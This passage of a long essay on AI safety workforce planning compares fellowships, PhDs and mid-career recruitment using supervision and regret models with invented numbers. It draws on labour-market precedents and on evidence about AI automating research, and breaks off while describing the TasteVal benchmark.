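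There can be too few jobs for new fellows even when employers want more people. Kidd says hiring managers tell him they have the money and a clear need, but that most candidates aren't good enough. Experienced supervisors are scarce, so employers look for people who will soon be able to manage others. A fellow who can run experiments but needs someone else to choose them is competing with many others like her.

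## Why is the field short of senior researchers, and can it get more quickly?

AI safety organisations turn away far more juniors than they hire, partly because they have too few senior people to supervise more. Training more juniors can't fix the shortage of senior people soon, because someone who starts in 2027 probably won't be senior before 2030, and perhaps not before 2032. Experienced people from other fields could be ready much sooner and take up less of the supervisors' time. Several new programmes started recruiting them in 2026, but it is too early to know how many will become good safety researchers.

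### Why employers want people who need little supervision

MATS Research conducted 23 interviews with employers and funders in late 2025 and concluded that a lack of supervisors is a major bottleneck for technical organisations. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring gets worse, so even a well-funded organisation can't take on many juniors. If it grows too fast, it risks overwhelming its senior researchers. Employers therefore hire very selectively. They want people who can set an agenda, work alone and contribute at once, and most who can are already senior.

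The shortage lasts because a junior becomes senior largely by working under someone experienced for several years, and an employer that can't spare a supervisor won't give her that chance. A student who finishes a fellowship in August 2027 may have learned a lot from her mentor in twelve weeks, but her next employer has to decide whether it has the time to teach her the rest. Employers put so much weight on a recommendation from a researcher they trust because a bad hire uses up supervision time that they can't replace.

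Some vacancies have causes that more mentors wouldn't do much to fix. A few of the larger organisations had room for more staff but couldn't get approval to hire them. AI companies also need engineers who can build safety methods into their products, for example by reducing harmful outputs without making a model worse at coding or following instructions. This work takes years of industry experience, and the companies mostly fill these jobs with engineers they already employ.

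Incentives probably worsen the shortage of supervisors. A small non-profit that spends three years turning a junior into a research lead pays for all of her training, and an AI company can then hire her away with a much higher salary. The field still gains, but the non-profit would have done better to hire someone already trained. MATS Research found a related mismatch. Employers mostly want iterators to work on existing agendas, although the field might gain more from people who can set new ones.

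### How good is the evidence?

MATS Research describes its study as a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study. John Teichman of MATS did all the interviews and the analysis. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and fewer of the interviews were about governance. MATS runs the largest fellowship, and it concludes, among other things, that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring. That may well be true, but the claim would be more convincing from an organisation that doesn't run one.

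Employers are biased too, since almost any employer would like staff who need no training. Better evidence of a shortage would be how long senior posts stay vacant, how many juniors each senior already supervises, and whether seniors' pay is rising faster than juniors'. Nobody seems to have published these figures for AI safety.

A reader asked MATS whether anyone had checked how well its 2024 report on talent needs had held up. MATS said it hadn't specifically checked, but its impression was that the report's categories of researcher still made sense and that its predictions had been roughly right about the direction of change.

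*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also concludes that the field attracts plenty of young researchers but has too few people to mentor them. Weronika Żurek collected all the material she could find for it in late April 2026. Her conclusion is not really independent confirmation, because her main source on this point is the MATS interviews, along with research by BlueDot, a training organisation. She also warns that, outside grantmaking, she relied heavily on MATS and Ryan Kidd.

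The gaps in her evidence are perhaps more informative. She found no reliable count of the people working full-time on AI safety in 2026, almost nothing public about what governance organisations need, and no solid data on whether the field has enough leaders. She points out that a shortage of leaders would be hard to see from outside, because when an organisation can't find one, a researcher may take the leadership post out of a sense of duty, which leaves the field with one fewer researcher.

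Funders could benefit from hiring some of the same people, but a grantmaker told Żurek that the field usually loses so much when an effective senior person moves into grantmaking that the move may not be worth it. The grantmaker added that foundations often do better to hire someone young and give them time to learn.

The shortage is probably real, though nobody knows how big it is. Rapid growth is another reason to believe in it. In a team that triples each year, as Kidd says Anthropic's alignment science team has, at least two-thirds of the members joined within the past year. Some of them will have come from other safety teams, but a field growing at anything like that rate would still run short of experienced people, even if every junior eventually became excellent.

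### A simple model of supervision

This example uses invented numbers to show how the shortage works. Suppose the field has 200 senior researchers who each supervise three juniors, for a total of 600 training places. If training takes five years and the places are always full, 120 juniors finish each year. If 40% of them become senior, the field gains 48 senior researchers a year, or 24%, not counting departures.

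Now suppose a faster kind of training takes three years, but only 20% of juniors become senior. More people finish each year, but fewer new seniors emerge:

| | Five-year training | Three-year training |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors who finish each year | 120 | 200 |
| Share who become senior | 40% | 20% |
| New seniors each year | 48 | 40 |
| Growth in seniors before departures | 24% | 20% |
| Growth if 10% of seniors leave each year | 14% | 10% |
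| Juniors who finish without becoming senior | 72 | 160 |

The number of new senior researchers each year is the number of training places times the success rate, divided by the years of training. The faster training is 40% shorter, so it produces more senior researchers each year only if the success rate falls by less than 40%, which here means it must stay above 24%.

That rule treats the number of places as fixed. In a growing field, faster training does somewhat better than the rule suggests, because its graduates can start supervising sooner. With five-year training, each senior's three juniors produce 1.2 new seniors, so the number of seniors multiplies by 2.2 every five years. With three-year training, they produce 0.6, so the number multiplies by 1.6 every three years. Both rates come to about 17% a year in the long run. (This is below the first-year growth in the table because new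 seniors' juniors take years to finish training.) After fifteen years, the field would have about 10.6 times as many seniors as it started with under the slower training and 10.5 times as many under the faster.

But faster training also leaves many more people who finish without becoming senior. They can be useful contributors, which may matter most if transformative AI is close. If they stay in the field, though, someone has to direct their work. Suppose each needs half as much supervision as a junior. With five-year training, the 48 new seniors open up 144 places and the contributors take 36, leaving 108 for additional newcomers. With three-year training, the 40 new seniors open up 120 places and the contributors take 80, leaving only 40.

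So the choice depends mostly on the two success rates, which nobody knows. The number of places is also a guess, but Żurek expects at least 2,000 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, so supervision will be a problem unless that guess is far too low.

### Why training more people helps only later

Each year's new senior researchers started training years earlier. To get 48 of them in 2026 from five-year training, the field would have needed 120 juniors to start in 2021, when it was much smaller. If only 60 started then, the field gets 24 new seniors this year, and nothing anyone decides now can change that. But larger groups have started in the last few years, so the shortage should ease a bit by around 2030 without any new policy, unless the number of juniors keeps growing just as fast.

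Suppose funders persuade every senior to take on a fourth junior in June 2027, so that 200 extra juniors start training. If training takes five years and 40% succeed, the field gains 80 seniors, but not until June 2032. On Toby Ord's forecast, there is about a 25% chance that transformative AI will have arrived by then. On the AI Futures Project's November forecast, the chance of TED-AI by then is roughly 69–83% without a slowdown. If training took three years and 20% succeeded, the field would gain 40 seniors in June 2030. On Ord's forecast, the chance that transformative AI will have arrived by that date is about 16%.

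Supervising the extra juniors would immediately reduce the time seniors have for research. If each junior takes a tenth of a senior's working time, the field loses the equivalent of 20 full-time senior researchers, or 100 years of senior research by June 2032. The 80 new seniors could make up for that in 15 months, if they have that long. The net loss would be smaller, because juniors do useful research while they train.

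The fourth junior might also leave each senior with too little time per junior. If the success rate fell from 40% to 30%, four juniors would produce only as many new seniors as three did at 40%, so the extra training would add no seniors.

### Making supervision go further

Research managers could help more quickly, because they do part of the supervising and leave the scientific judgement to the mentor. Żurek finds that they are particularly hard to recruit, even though a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher. She suggests that some aspiring researchers could achieve more by managing other researchers.

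MATS mentors said they gained roughly 10% from research managers. If that gain went into supervising more juniors, the field in the example would have 60 more places and eventually about five more new seniors a year. That is a modest increase, but the extra juniors would be doing research within months.

People who hire research managers disagree about whether the job requires a research background. Some think that even a strong project manager would struggle without one. Others think an outsider can pick it up in weeks and that experience of managing people matters more. One person who has hired many technical staff would rather turn a researcher into a manager than the reverse, reasoning that people can learn management at work, but an organisation can't teach a manager enough technical knowledge to set good research priorities.

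New AI safety managers typically get no training, according to *what 27 ai safety generalists are building this summer*. It covers projects from the Generator Residency, a three-month programme that Kairos and Constellation run in Berkeley. One resident, Joe Hajj, interviewed more than ten managers about their difficulties and designed a series of workshops based on their answers.

Another resident, Harry Waterman, was testing a platform to connect promising fellows with projects that busy experts have suggested. An expert might be able to describe a good project in an afternoon, which takes far less time than meeting someone every week for months. But the platform would work best for fellows who can already run a project alone, and employers already want those fellows.

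The field can also use supervisors it doesn't employ. PhD students learn to do research from professors, whom safety organisations usually weren't counting on to train their juniors, so these students usually don't take supervisors away from anyone else in AI safety. At the current rate of American computer science doctorates, roughly 10,000 students who will eventually finish are in training at any one time, compared with 600 places in the example.

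This is a good argument for slow training, and the break-even ratio leaves it out because it counts only what one person would produce on each route, not the time she takes from the people around her. But Adam Gleave admits that PhD students learn very little about judging whether a result would matter for safety. A graduate may therefore still need some of a safety researcher's time, although probably much less than a beginner does.

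### Recruiting people who are already senior

Someone who has run a research group for ten years has already had most of the training a junior needs. To compare the two, it helps to work out how much supervision the field spends on each new senior. The figures for experienced recruits are as invented as the others, with the same low success rate as the three-year training:

| Trainee | Years of supervision | Share who become senior | Supervision per new senior |
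|---|---|---|---|
| Junior, five-year training | 5 | 40% | 12.5 years |
| Junior, three-year training | 3 | 20% | 15 years |
| Experienced recruit, fast transition | 0.5 | 20% | 2.5 years |
| Experienced recruit, slow transition | 2 | 20% | 10 years |

If experienced recruits need only six months of supervision, they are a better use of supervisors' time than the five-year juniors as long as more than 4% of them become senior safety researchers, which is a very low threshold.

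Anthropic (2026) is trying something like this with its new Residency. It is looking for professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and very experienced ("staff-level") engineers, who don't need a background in machine learning. Placements last six weeks, three months or six months. Residents work on problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined, with regular one-on-one mentoring, time for self-study and a computing budget. Anthropic wants every resident to be able to continue in AI research full-time by the end, there or elsewhere.

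Anthropic argues that as models improve, AI research depends more on framing an agenda and judging what is worth doing, and that senior people in quantitative fields are often already good at both. It adds that many of its senior researchers started out as physicists, mathematicians, neuroscientists or software engineers. So people can make the switch, but these examples don't show how many tried and failed, or how many years the successful ones needed.

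Applications closed on 22 November, so nobody will know for a while how these residents do. Anthropic wants people who can frame a research agenda, but it gives them problems from its own researchers. That is probably sensible for someone new to the subject. Still, a physics professor who spends six weeks on someone else's problem won't have shown that she can choose good problems in AI safety.

Experienced people need less supervision, but they are expensive. Anthropic pays residents the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, so a six-month placement costs $175,000 to $250,000. The same money would cover a typical American PhD stipend for about four to six years. If Kidd is right that employers have money but lack good candidates, the reduced supervision is probably worth the expense, at least for large companies.

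MATS runs its own, slower residency. Its Bridge track takes established machine learning professors, policy researchers and senior people from industry who want to move into AI safety. MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* lists the obstacles they are expected to face. They need time to learn the context and work out how their research would reduce risk, they have no visible record of safety work, and they have too few people to discuss ideas with. The Anchor track offers capable researchers a two-year staff research post as an alternative to a PhD or postdoc.

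MATS has at most 30 residents a year. If most of them became senior, they would add substantially to the 48 new seniors a year in the example. Constellation also has a year-long salaried residency, in which experienced researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs pursue their own projects, according to its *Advancing AI safety collaboration, talent, and insight*.

A professor can bring more to the field than her own research. Suppose she spends a sabbatical on the Bridge track, then returns to her university and moves her group of five students into AI safety. The field gains a supervisor and five training places at once. If she joins a company instead, the company gains a senior researcher, but her students lose their adviser. A funder that wants to increase the supply of senior researchers would probably get more from a professor who returns to her university.

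Not all of these programmes are meant to recruit future leads in technical safety research. Anthropic's posting for a *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* offers experts in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy or law $100,000 to $167,000 for four months. Fellows mainly test and improve Claude's reasoning in their own field, and people still finishing a PhD can apply.

Security specialists may be the easiest people to bring in, because much of their knowledge carries over. AI companies need them to protect models and internal systems from theft and attack. Żurek cites an analysis of the 80,000 Hours job board in which nearly half of the posts at AI companies required information security skills, yet very few programmes train people for this work. She adds that AI's hacking abilities could soon change the demand.

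The programmes that do exist are short. The *Heron AI Security Fellowship* (2025) is a mostly remote, four-month programme that places experienced cybersecurity professionals in small research teams with expert advisers. AISB, the AI Security Bootcamp, spends seven days teaching experienced security professionals about threats to the most advanced AI systems. Existing AI security training tends to neglect these threats and focus on attacks on applications, such as jailbreaks.

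M3 is newer still. Fernando Smith was building it during the Generator Residency in summer 2026 as a "mentorless matching platform for AI security". By November, Larkin listed it as a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. If M3 still runs without mentors, it would be unusually easy to expand, because it would use none of the supervision the field is short of.

Persuading experienced people to switch, and employers to hire them, may be harder than training them. Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton ran Lateral Workshop, a free three-day event in Berkeley in September 2026, because they thought mid-career professionals were put off by the risk to their income and reputation, and by an unfamiliar field where they knew few people. Employers also rely on recommendations from people they trust, which makes switching harder. A physics professor may have excellent references, but probably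 none from anyone a safety organisation knows. A residency would at least give her a mentor who could vouch for her.

### Do newcomers need weeks or years?

These programmes last from seven days to two years, partly because people disagree about how much an experienced newcomer has to learn. Several people who run safety organisations think a competent senior professional can learn enough about AI safety in a few weeks. In their view, professional judgement, outside contacts and experience of running organisations take years or decades to build, and senior professionals already have them.

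Sceptics reply that a few weeks would be enough only with a lot of individual mentoring, which hardly anyone provides, and they suspect that the optimists have low standards. People in AI safety see the problem in very different ways, and a newcomer can reduce these views to a few bullet points and wrongly believe she understands them.

Żurek is closer to the sceptics, at least about field-building, which includes running fellowships and advising donors. She thinks even a junior field-builder needs a deep understanding of the risks and a broad network. She learned the work full-time with a mentor through the Astra fellowship, and can't imagine someone from outside the AI safety community doing it without a similar opportunity. One commenter thought she was looking for recruits in too small a group, and pointed out that the environmental, labour and health movements have been building fields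 for decades and that tens of thousands of people work in such roles.

The answer probably depends on the job. The optimists are mostly talking about operations and management. A security engineer needs to know what an attacker would want from an AI company, but can do excellent work without an opinion on which alignment agenda is most promising. A research lead needs a good opinion on that. The physics professor has spent years learning which questions matter in physics, and some of that judgement may not carry over to AI safety.

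So the sceptics may well be right about research leads, but recruiting experienced people could still make sense. If they need two years of supervision instead of six months, they are still a better use of supervisors' time than juniors who need five years, as long as more than 16% become senior. If each of them also takes three times as much of a mentor's attention as a junior, that threshold rises to 48%. Recruiting them would then save supervision only if they were more likely than juniors to succeed, which is plausible for people with a strong record but far from certain. Those who started in June 2027 would still be ready by the middle of 2029, three years before juniors who began five-year training on the same day.

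## What is lost by switching too early, and what by switching too late?

If the student takes a fellowship and transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2045, she loses more than ten years of work as a better researcher, and the chance to train others during that time. If she does a PhD and it arrives in 2029, she loses about a year of useful work, but at a time when it may have mattered much more than usual.

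### What each mistake costs one person

Suppose she can start either route in January 2027. On the fast route, she trains for half a year and then does 1 unit of useful research a year. On the slow route, she does 0.3 units a year for five years and 2 units a year after that. Her regret, in the decision-theory sense, is the difference between what she achieves and what she would have achieved on the better route.

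| Transformative AI arrives | Output, fast route | Output, slow route | Regret after choosing fast | Regret after choosing slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 |
| January 2032 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 3.0 |
| January 2035 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| January 2037 | 9.5 | 11.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| January 2045 | 17.5 | 27.5 | 10.0 | 0 |

A PhD student is furthest behind the fellow if transformative AI arrives the month she finishes, when she has completed her training but not yet used it. After that she gains 1 unit a year on the fellow and catches up in January 2035. The regret from a late pivot therefore never exceeds 3 units, while the regret from an early pivot keeps growing until transformative AI arrives.

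Suppose the only possible dates are January 2029 and January 2037. The fast route has the higher expected output if the chance of the early date is above 2.0 / (2.0 + 0.9), or about 69%. If a unit of work counts three times as much in the early case, as Trevor Levin guessed for work before 2029, the threshold falls to 2.0 / (2.0 + 2.7), or about 43%. If the early date is January 2032 instead of 2029, the threshold is 40% even without the extra weight.

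Ord's forecast gives only about a 10% chance of arrival by January 2029, so the slow route is better either way. The AI Futures Project's November forecast implies roughly 45–70% for TED-AI by then, if 2028 follows the pattern of Kokotajlo's older forecast. That range is above 43% but mostly below 69%, so someone who believes the November forecast has to decide whether early work counts for more.

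Ord thinks it would be a mistake for her to choose only by minimizing her largest possible regret, and he includes this among 14 common errors about timelines in an interview with Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. With the dates 2029 and 2037, the most she can regret is 0.9 units after a PhD and 2.0 after a fellowship. By this rule she would do the PhD even if she were 90% sure of the early date, and would then expect to produce 1.7 units instead of the 2.3 expected from a fellowship.

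In practice, though, fear of regret probably pushes people away from long projects. Ord says they imagine spending years on a project that AI suddenly makes obsolete, and don't want to feel like a "chump". But they could feel that way even if the project was a good bet when they chose it.

### What an early pivot loses

In the table, the fellow never gets any better. If her output instead grows by 10% a year until January 2032 and then levels off, she produces 13.3 units by January 2037, more than the PhD student's 11.5. The PhD student doesn't catch up until late 2040. So the fellow may lose very little by pivoting early if it leads to a job where she keeps learning, but she loses much more if she spends the 2030s running experiments that other people chose.

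The people she would have trained may be a bigger loss. Suppose the PhD would have made her a research lead in January 2032, and she would then have supervised three juniors at a time, with 40% becoming leads after five years, as in the earlier supervision example. She would have trained 1.2 new leads by January 2037. If they supervised at the same rate, the field would have about 3.8 extra leads by January 2042, not counting her. If each would otherwise have been a contributor producing 1 unit a year instead of 2, together they would have added 17.5 units by January 2045, compared with 10 from her own research.

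That figure is too high if she would have become a lead on the fast route anyway, or if someone else would have trained the same people. It also depends heavily on when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives in January 2037, her trainees add nothing as leads, because the earliest of them will have only just finished training.

Some projects also need years of preparation before they produce anything. In the essay for Forethought, Ord lists several, including founding a research field, building an organisation, doing foundational research and training students. In 2009, he and Will MacAskill started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. More than 10,000 people have joined. About ten years ago, Ord met Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found the field of AI governance. Ord didn't know what the term meant, but the field now has hundreds of practitioners.

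Ord nearly made this mistake with *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, which he wasn't sure he should write because he thought AGI might be too close. He now often meets people working on the biggest risks who say the book inspired them. He later decided there was no time for another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so a new book would keep about 80% of its expected value.

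These are all successes, and Ord doesn't say how many similar projects failed. His argument is also stronger for founding a field than for doing a PhD. He told Wiblin that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value because AI could come first, and still be the best choice if it would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact. The PhD in the table only doubles her output, so losing half its value would cancel the advantage.

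An early pivot may also leave her with skills that are soon outdated. Ord points out that nine years before his essay, there were no large language models or transformers, the design they are built on. A fellow who spends 2027 learning the quirks of current models may find little of it useful in 2037. A thesis on those models would become outdated just as quickly, but the student might still have learned how to choose a new problem when the technology changed.

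### What a late pivot loses

If transformative AI arrives in January 2030, the PhD student in the table will have trained for three years and produced 0.9 units, compared with the fellow's 2.5. She will have learned a lot but had little chance to use it. She could drop her thesis and offer to help a safety team, but someone on the team would have to explain the work, give her access to the models and check her results when nobody has time to spare.

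More money wouldn't fix this quickly. According to Forethought's January 2026 research note on short timelines, the safety community would probably be short of people rather than money if timelines are short, because there would be little time to train new researchers and start new projects.

The same problem is worse for the field as a whole. Suppose funders pay mainly for doctorates until January 2030, then become convinced that transformative AI will arrive two years later. They can advertise new fellowships within weeks, but each fellowship needs mentors. If the 200 senior researchers from the earlier example each supervise three people at a time, the field can train at most 1,200 fellows a year in half-year programmes, however much the funders spend. Doubling that number would take another 200 senior researchers, who would have had to start their five-year training by January 2025.

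Many new PhD graduates would be available in 2030, some of them excellent researchers, but those who wrote their theses on other subjects would need mentors themselves. If the funders had paid for more fellowships in 2027, some fellows would have had about two and a half years of experience in safety work by 2030. Few would be research leads, but many could probably supervise a beginner on a well-defined project. A late pivot loses these mentors as well as the work they would have done.

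Either mistake can leave the field short of senior researchers. If the switch comes too early, the shortage becomes obvious in the mid-2030s, when people who left training in the late 2020s would have been leading teams. If it comes too late, the shortage becomes obvious when funders try to expand in a hurry, in 2030 in this example. The people available to fill the senior roles would be a better clue to which mistake the field had made than the number of seniors alone. After an early switch, they would be experienced contributors who have never set an agenda; after a late one, they would be good researchers who are new to safety.

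### Does work count for more if AI comes soon?

Levin's factor of three was a guess, and the Forethought note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill gives some reasons to think it is too high for most people. The note compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It uses "leverage" to mean how much good a strategy would do if a particular date turned out to be right, regardless of how likely that date is.

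The usual case for short timelines is that AI takeover is more likely and fewer people are working to prevent it. Taylor and MacAskill accept both points, but they add that preventing a takeover does more good if the future that follows is better. To estimate how good it would be, each of them guessed the chances that:

- fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything;
- no other catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, ruins the future;
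- enough people with good values have influence;
- those people don't go wrong later, for example by fixing their values too soon or failing to bargain with others.

Multiplying the four together gave Taylor 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and gave MacAskill 0.044 and 0.068. Preventing a takeover is therefore worth 29% more in the 2035 world by Taylor's figures, and 54% more by MacAskill's. To do as much good as cutting the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 world, a researcher would have to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

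They find it plausible that people who already know the field well and can do research or policy work immediately could manage this. They doubt that funders could, because much of the money would be hard to spend well by the end of 2027. They advise funders to concentrate on dates closer to 2035.

For people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing a coup carried out with AI, they tentatively recommend focusing on dates around 2045. This work helps only if humanity avoids a takeover, which they think is more likely if AI comes late.

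Their estimates would also change the regret table. Suppose a unit of work reduces risk three times as much in the early case, but the future is worth 29–54% more in the late case. The early work then counts for only about 1.9 to 2.3 times as much, and the threshold for choosing the fast route rises from 43% to between 49% and 53%. (The dates don't quite match, since the table uses 2029 and 2037.)

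The factor of three is also uncertain. Taylor and MacAskill say that the effective altruism community, which has supplied many of the people and much of the money for AI safety, has grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, the field would be between 2.1 and 6 times as large in 2037 as in 2029. If the value of one more person's work falls in proportion to the size of the field, early work counts for more by the same factor. After adjusting for the value of the future, the threshold could be between about 32% and 61%.

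For the student, the higher end seems more realistic. She doesn't yet know the field well, and even on the fast route she would have only a year and a half of research experience by January 2029. Her mentor may have three times the usual leverage in those months, but that is also a reason for the mentor to spend less time teaching her.

These numbers are very rough. Taylor and MacAskill say that with a slightly different model, or on a different day, they could easily have rated the future after a takeover-free 2027 as the best of the three. Before the exercise, they had expected the longest timelines to come out best. They changed their minds mainly because they hadn't fully considered how much more likely China would be to gain a decisive lead if timelines were that long. Taylor's figures for 2027 and 2035 are four to five times as high as MacAskill's, though they agree fairly well on the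 ratio between the two years.

### Is it easier to change to a long plan than to a short one?

One reason to act on short timelines is that mistakes may be easier to fix. Delaney argues in *What timelines to act on*, much as Lawsen does, that moving from short-term to long-term plans is easier than the reverse, because if timelines turn out to be long, there is still time to switch.

The practical steps are easier when switching from a PhD to faster training than the other way around. A PhD student can leave in a few weeks. If a fellow decides in January 2029 that she wants a PhD, she has just missed the December deadlines. She applies the following December and starts in September 2030, twenty months after deciding, with five more years of training ahead of her.

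Whether she should go back for a PhD depends on how much time is left. Suppose she chose the fast route because she expected transformative AI in January 2029, and it didn't come. If it arrives in January 2037, starting a PhD in September 2030 gives her a total of 7.3 units, less than the 9.5 she would produce by staying where she was. Even if a university let her start on the day she changed her mind, her total would be 9.0. To gain anything from a PhD, she would have had to start before July 2028, when she couldn't yet know that her early date was wrong.

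If transformative AI arrives in January 2045, going back for a PhD does help. She produces 23.3 units, compared with 17.5 if she never does one and 27.5 if she had started in 2027. She recovers more than half of what she lost by choosing the fast route.

A student who leaves a PhD early usually recovers less. If she learns in January 2028 that transformative AI is a year away, leaves at once and spends half a year in a fellowship, she produces 0.8 units instead of 0.6, while the fellow produces 1.5. With less than about nine months' warning, she would do better to stay, because the fellowship would use up most of the time left. Delaney's argument is therefore right if AI arrives very late. But in the range of dates where the student is most likely to be unsure, neither change of plan helps her much.

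A leave of absence would make it easier to go back, because she wouldn't have to reapply. But people who take leave don't always return. Levin, for example, is on a four-year leave from a master's degree and probably won't go back.

What she loses also depends on the kind of long-term plan she gives up or takes on. Levin considers a master's fairly flexible, since the graduate can use it on whatever problems turn out to matter. Research aimed specifically at a distant date is riskier, because researchers have to guess what AI will look like by then and many more people may be working on the problem. By the same reasoning, a PhD that teaches general research skills is easier to redirect than one built around a single prediction about AI in 2040.

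The argument about flexibility is weakest for the field as a whole. Taylor and MacAskill agree that urgent work can build a community of researchers who later turn to other problems, but they also say that people can't always postpone long-term work without losing something. A field that grows by 20% a year is about six times as large after ten years. If it stood still for the first eight, it would have to grow by about 150% a year for the last two to reach the same size. More than four-fifths of its members would then have less than two years' experience, and very few people would be available to teach them.

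### Shortages and gluts in other professions

Economists have studied a similar problem in engineering, where employers have complained of shortages and then, a few years later, graduates have struggled to find work. Freeman (1976), in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers*, studied the American market from 1948 to 1972 and explained this pattern with a cobweb model, named after the shape it makes on a graph.

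The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) illustrates the model with the founding of NASA in 1958, when US demand for engineers jumped. Training new engineers took four years, so until then employers could only compete for existing ones, and salaries rose. The high salaries led many students to enrol in engineering. When they graduated four years later, salaries fell and enrolment dropped, which led to the next shortage.

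Suppose an industry has 100 engineers at a salary index of 100, and a jump in demand pushes the index to 120. Each extra engineer lowers the index by one point, and each point above 100 attracts 0.8 more engineers four years later. After four years there are 116 engineers and the index has fallen to 104. The number of engineers then drops to 103 after eight years and rises to 113 after twelve. It eventually settles at about 109, but only after more than a decade of too many engineers or too few.

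Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, doubted that students are so short-sighted. In their model, students estimate what engineers will earn over a career, and are less likely to enrol if many others are already in training. The model fitted American data reasonably well. According to the National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, which describes an earlier version of the work, the model implies smaller swings than a cobweb model does. Enrolment was still very sensitive to career prospects. Ryoo and Rosen concluded that governments shouldn't subsidise technical training ahead of demand unless they know more about the future than students and employers do.

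That is a serious challenge to funders who want to train safety researchers for 2032. But economists at the National Academies workshop doubted that the model would work as well for PhDs. The training takes much longer, and a change in demand appears in the data only years later. Research grants also create demand for graduate students, whether or not there will be jobs for them when they finish.

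American biomedical research is the closest precedent. Congress roughly doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health, from $13.7 billion in 1998 to almost $28.1 billion in 2004. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* (Blume-Kohout and Clack, 2013) found that PhD enrolment rose with the budget, and that these students graduated just as the budget stopped growing. From 2006, universities generally produced more PhDs than job growth could absorb. Graduates spent longer in temporary research posts, and their starting pay fell relative to pay in other careers.

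Students seem to have paid most attention to conditions at the time they applied. A 1% rise in current relative wages was associated with about 3.4% more enrolment, and each extra NIH-funded student place brought in about one more new student that same year. The exact figures are uncertain because there are only about a dozen years of data. The second result should worry AI safety funders. If they pay for more places, students will probably fill them quickly, but quick enrolment won't show that anyone will need those students in six years.

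Better forecasting might not remove the swings. *Enrollment Responses to Labour Market Conditions* (Majumdar and Shimmotsu, 2006) studied Canadian scientists and engineers with a model in which students anticipate the future. After a one-time improvement in research funding, the number of science graduates rose, then fell below its normal level and stayed there for a long time.

Complaints from employers don't prove a shortage either. Kuehn and Salzman point out that economists who checked early claims of an engineer shortage in America found little sign of one in wages, employment or graduation numbers. Funders would need the same kinds of figures for AI safety.

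Ryoo and Rosen's advice is less convincing for AI safety than for ordinary engineering. Salaries at safety organisations don't reflect how much harm the work might prevent, so too few people might enter the field even if everyone could see the future clearly. That is a good reason to subsidise training in general, but the choice between funding fellowships and funding PhDs depends on when funders expect transformative AI, and students can read the same forecasts as funders.

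Shorter training should make the swings smaller. The National Academy of Engineering says this happened when the United States expanded temporary visas for skilled workers in 1990. Employers could then recruit engineers from abroad within about a year instead of waiting four years for new graduates. Fellowships can do much the same for research contributors, and a programme that trains too many of them one year can cut its next cohort. Research leads take too long to train for that. Students who start a five-year PhD because leads are scarce in 2027 won't finish until 2032, and if transformative AI arrives that January, the field won't have time to correct the number.

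## Does AI that does research make long training more or less valuable?

Research leads take so long to train that AI may be doing part of their work by the time they are ready. Some people expect AI to take over the coding and experiments, which would make experienced researchers' judgement the scarce input. Others expect AI to acquire that judgement too, in which case the years researchers spend developing it would be largely wasted.

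Which parts of research AI takes over could decide whether a PhD is worth doing. Suppose half the value of research comes from running experiments and half from choosing them. Suppose also that a PhD graduate is no better than a former fellow at running experiments but twice as good at choosing them. She is then 1.5 times as productive overall, which is just enough to justify the PhD if her median estimate for transformative AI is ten years away. If AI takes over running the experiments, she becomes twice as productive as the former fellow. If AI then learns to choose experiments as well as she does, her advantage disappears.

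### Why experienced judgement may become scarcer

The employers MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 mostly expected judgement to become more valuable. Some teams at AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and teams were moving towards agents that build whole features by themselves. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools than juniors. They noticed when AI had designed the code badly and told it what to fix, while juniors often accepted the code as it was, and someone had to rewrite it later.

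These employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, so starting sometime between late 2027 and late 2030. Most of the technical organisations also expected connectors, the people who open up new lines of work, to become more valuable within two years. In a reply to a reader, MATS added that AI companies still want iterators but admit that AI will largely replace iterators' skills in a few years. The companies now look for iterators who have exceptional research taste or are partly connectors.

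Usage data from AI agents fits this view. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People typically decided what to do and Claude decided how. The more someone knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. People from every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks, which suggests that knowing how to program now matters less than knowing what to build.

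A student who finishes a fellowship at the end of 2027 would start looking for contributor jobs just as demand for them may begin to fall. She might have until about 2030 to become more than a contributor. A PhD would keep her out of that market, but she would need to be good enough to lead in 2033.

The employers' views may also be out of date. MATS interviewed them in the last quarter of 2025, and AI has become much better at choosing experiments since then. Many of the employers are senior researchers, who might naturally expect senior judgement to stay valuable.

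### Why AI may acquire the judgement too

The best evidence that AI is learning to choose experiments comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). They built eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts, and kept the details secret so that no model could have seen the answers. In each run, the model under test describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, the same one every time, writes the code, runs it on a single GPU and reports the results. The model then chooses the next experiment, continuing until it has used 40 hours of GPU time or five days have passed.

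Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts had the same coding agent and limits, but couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two of them tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard.

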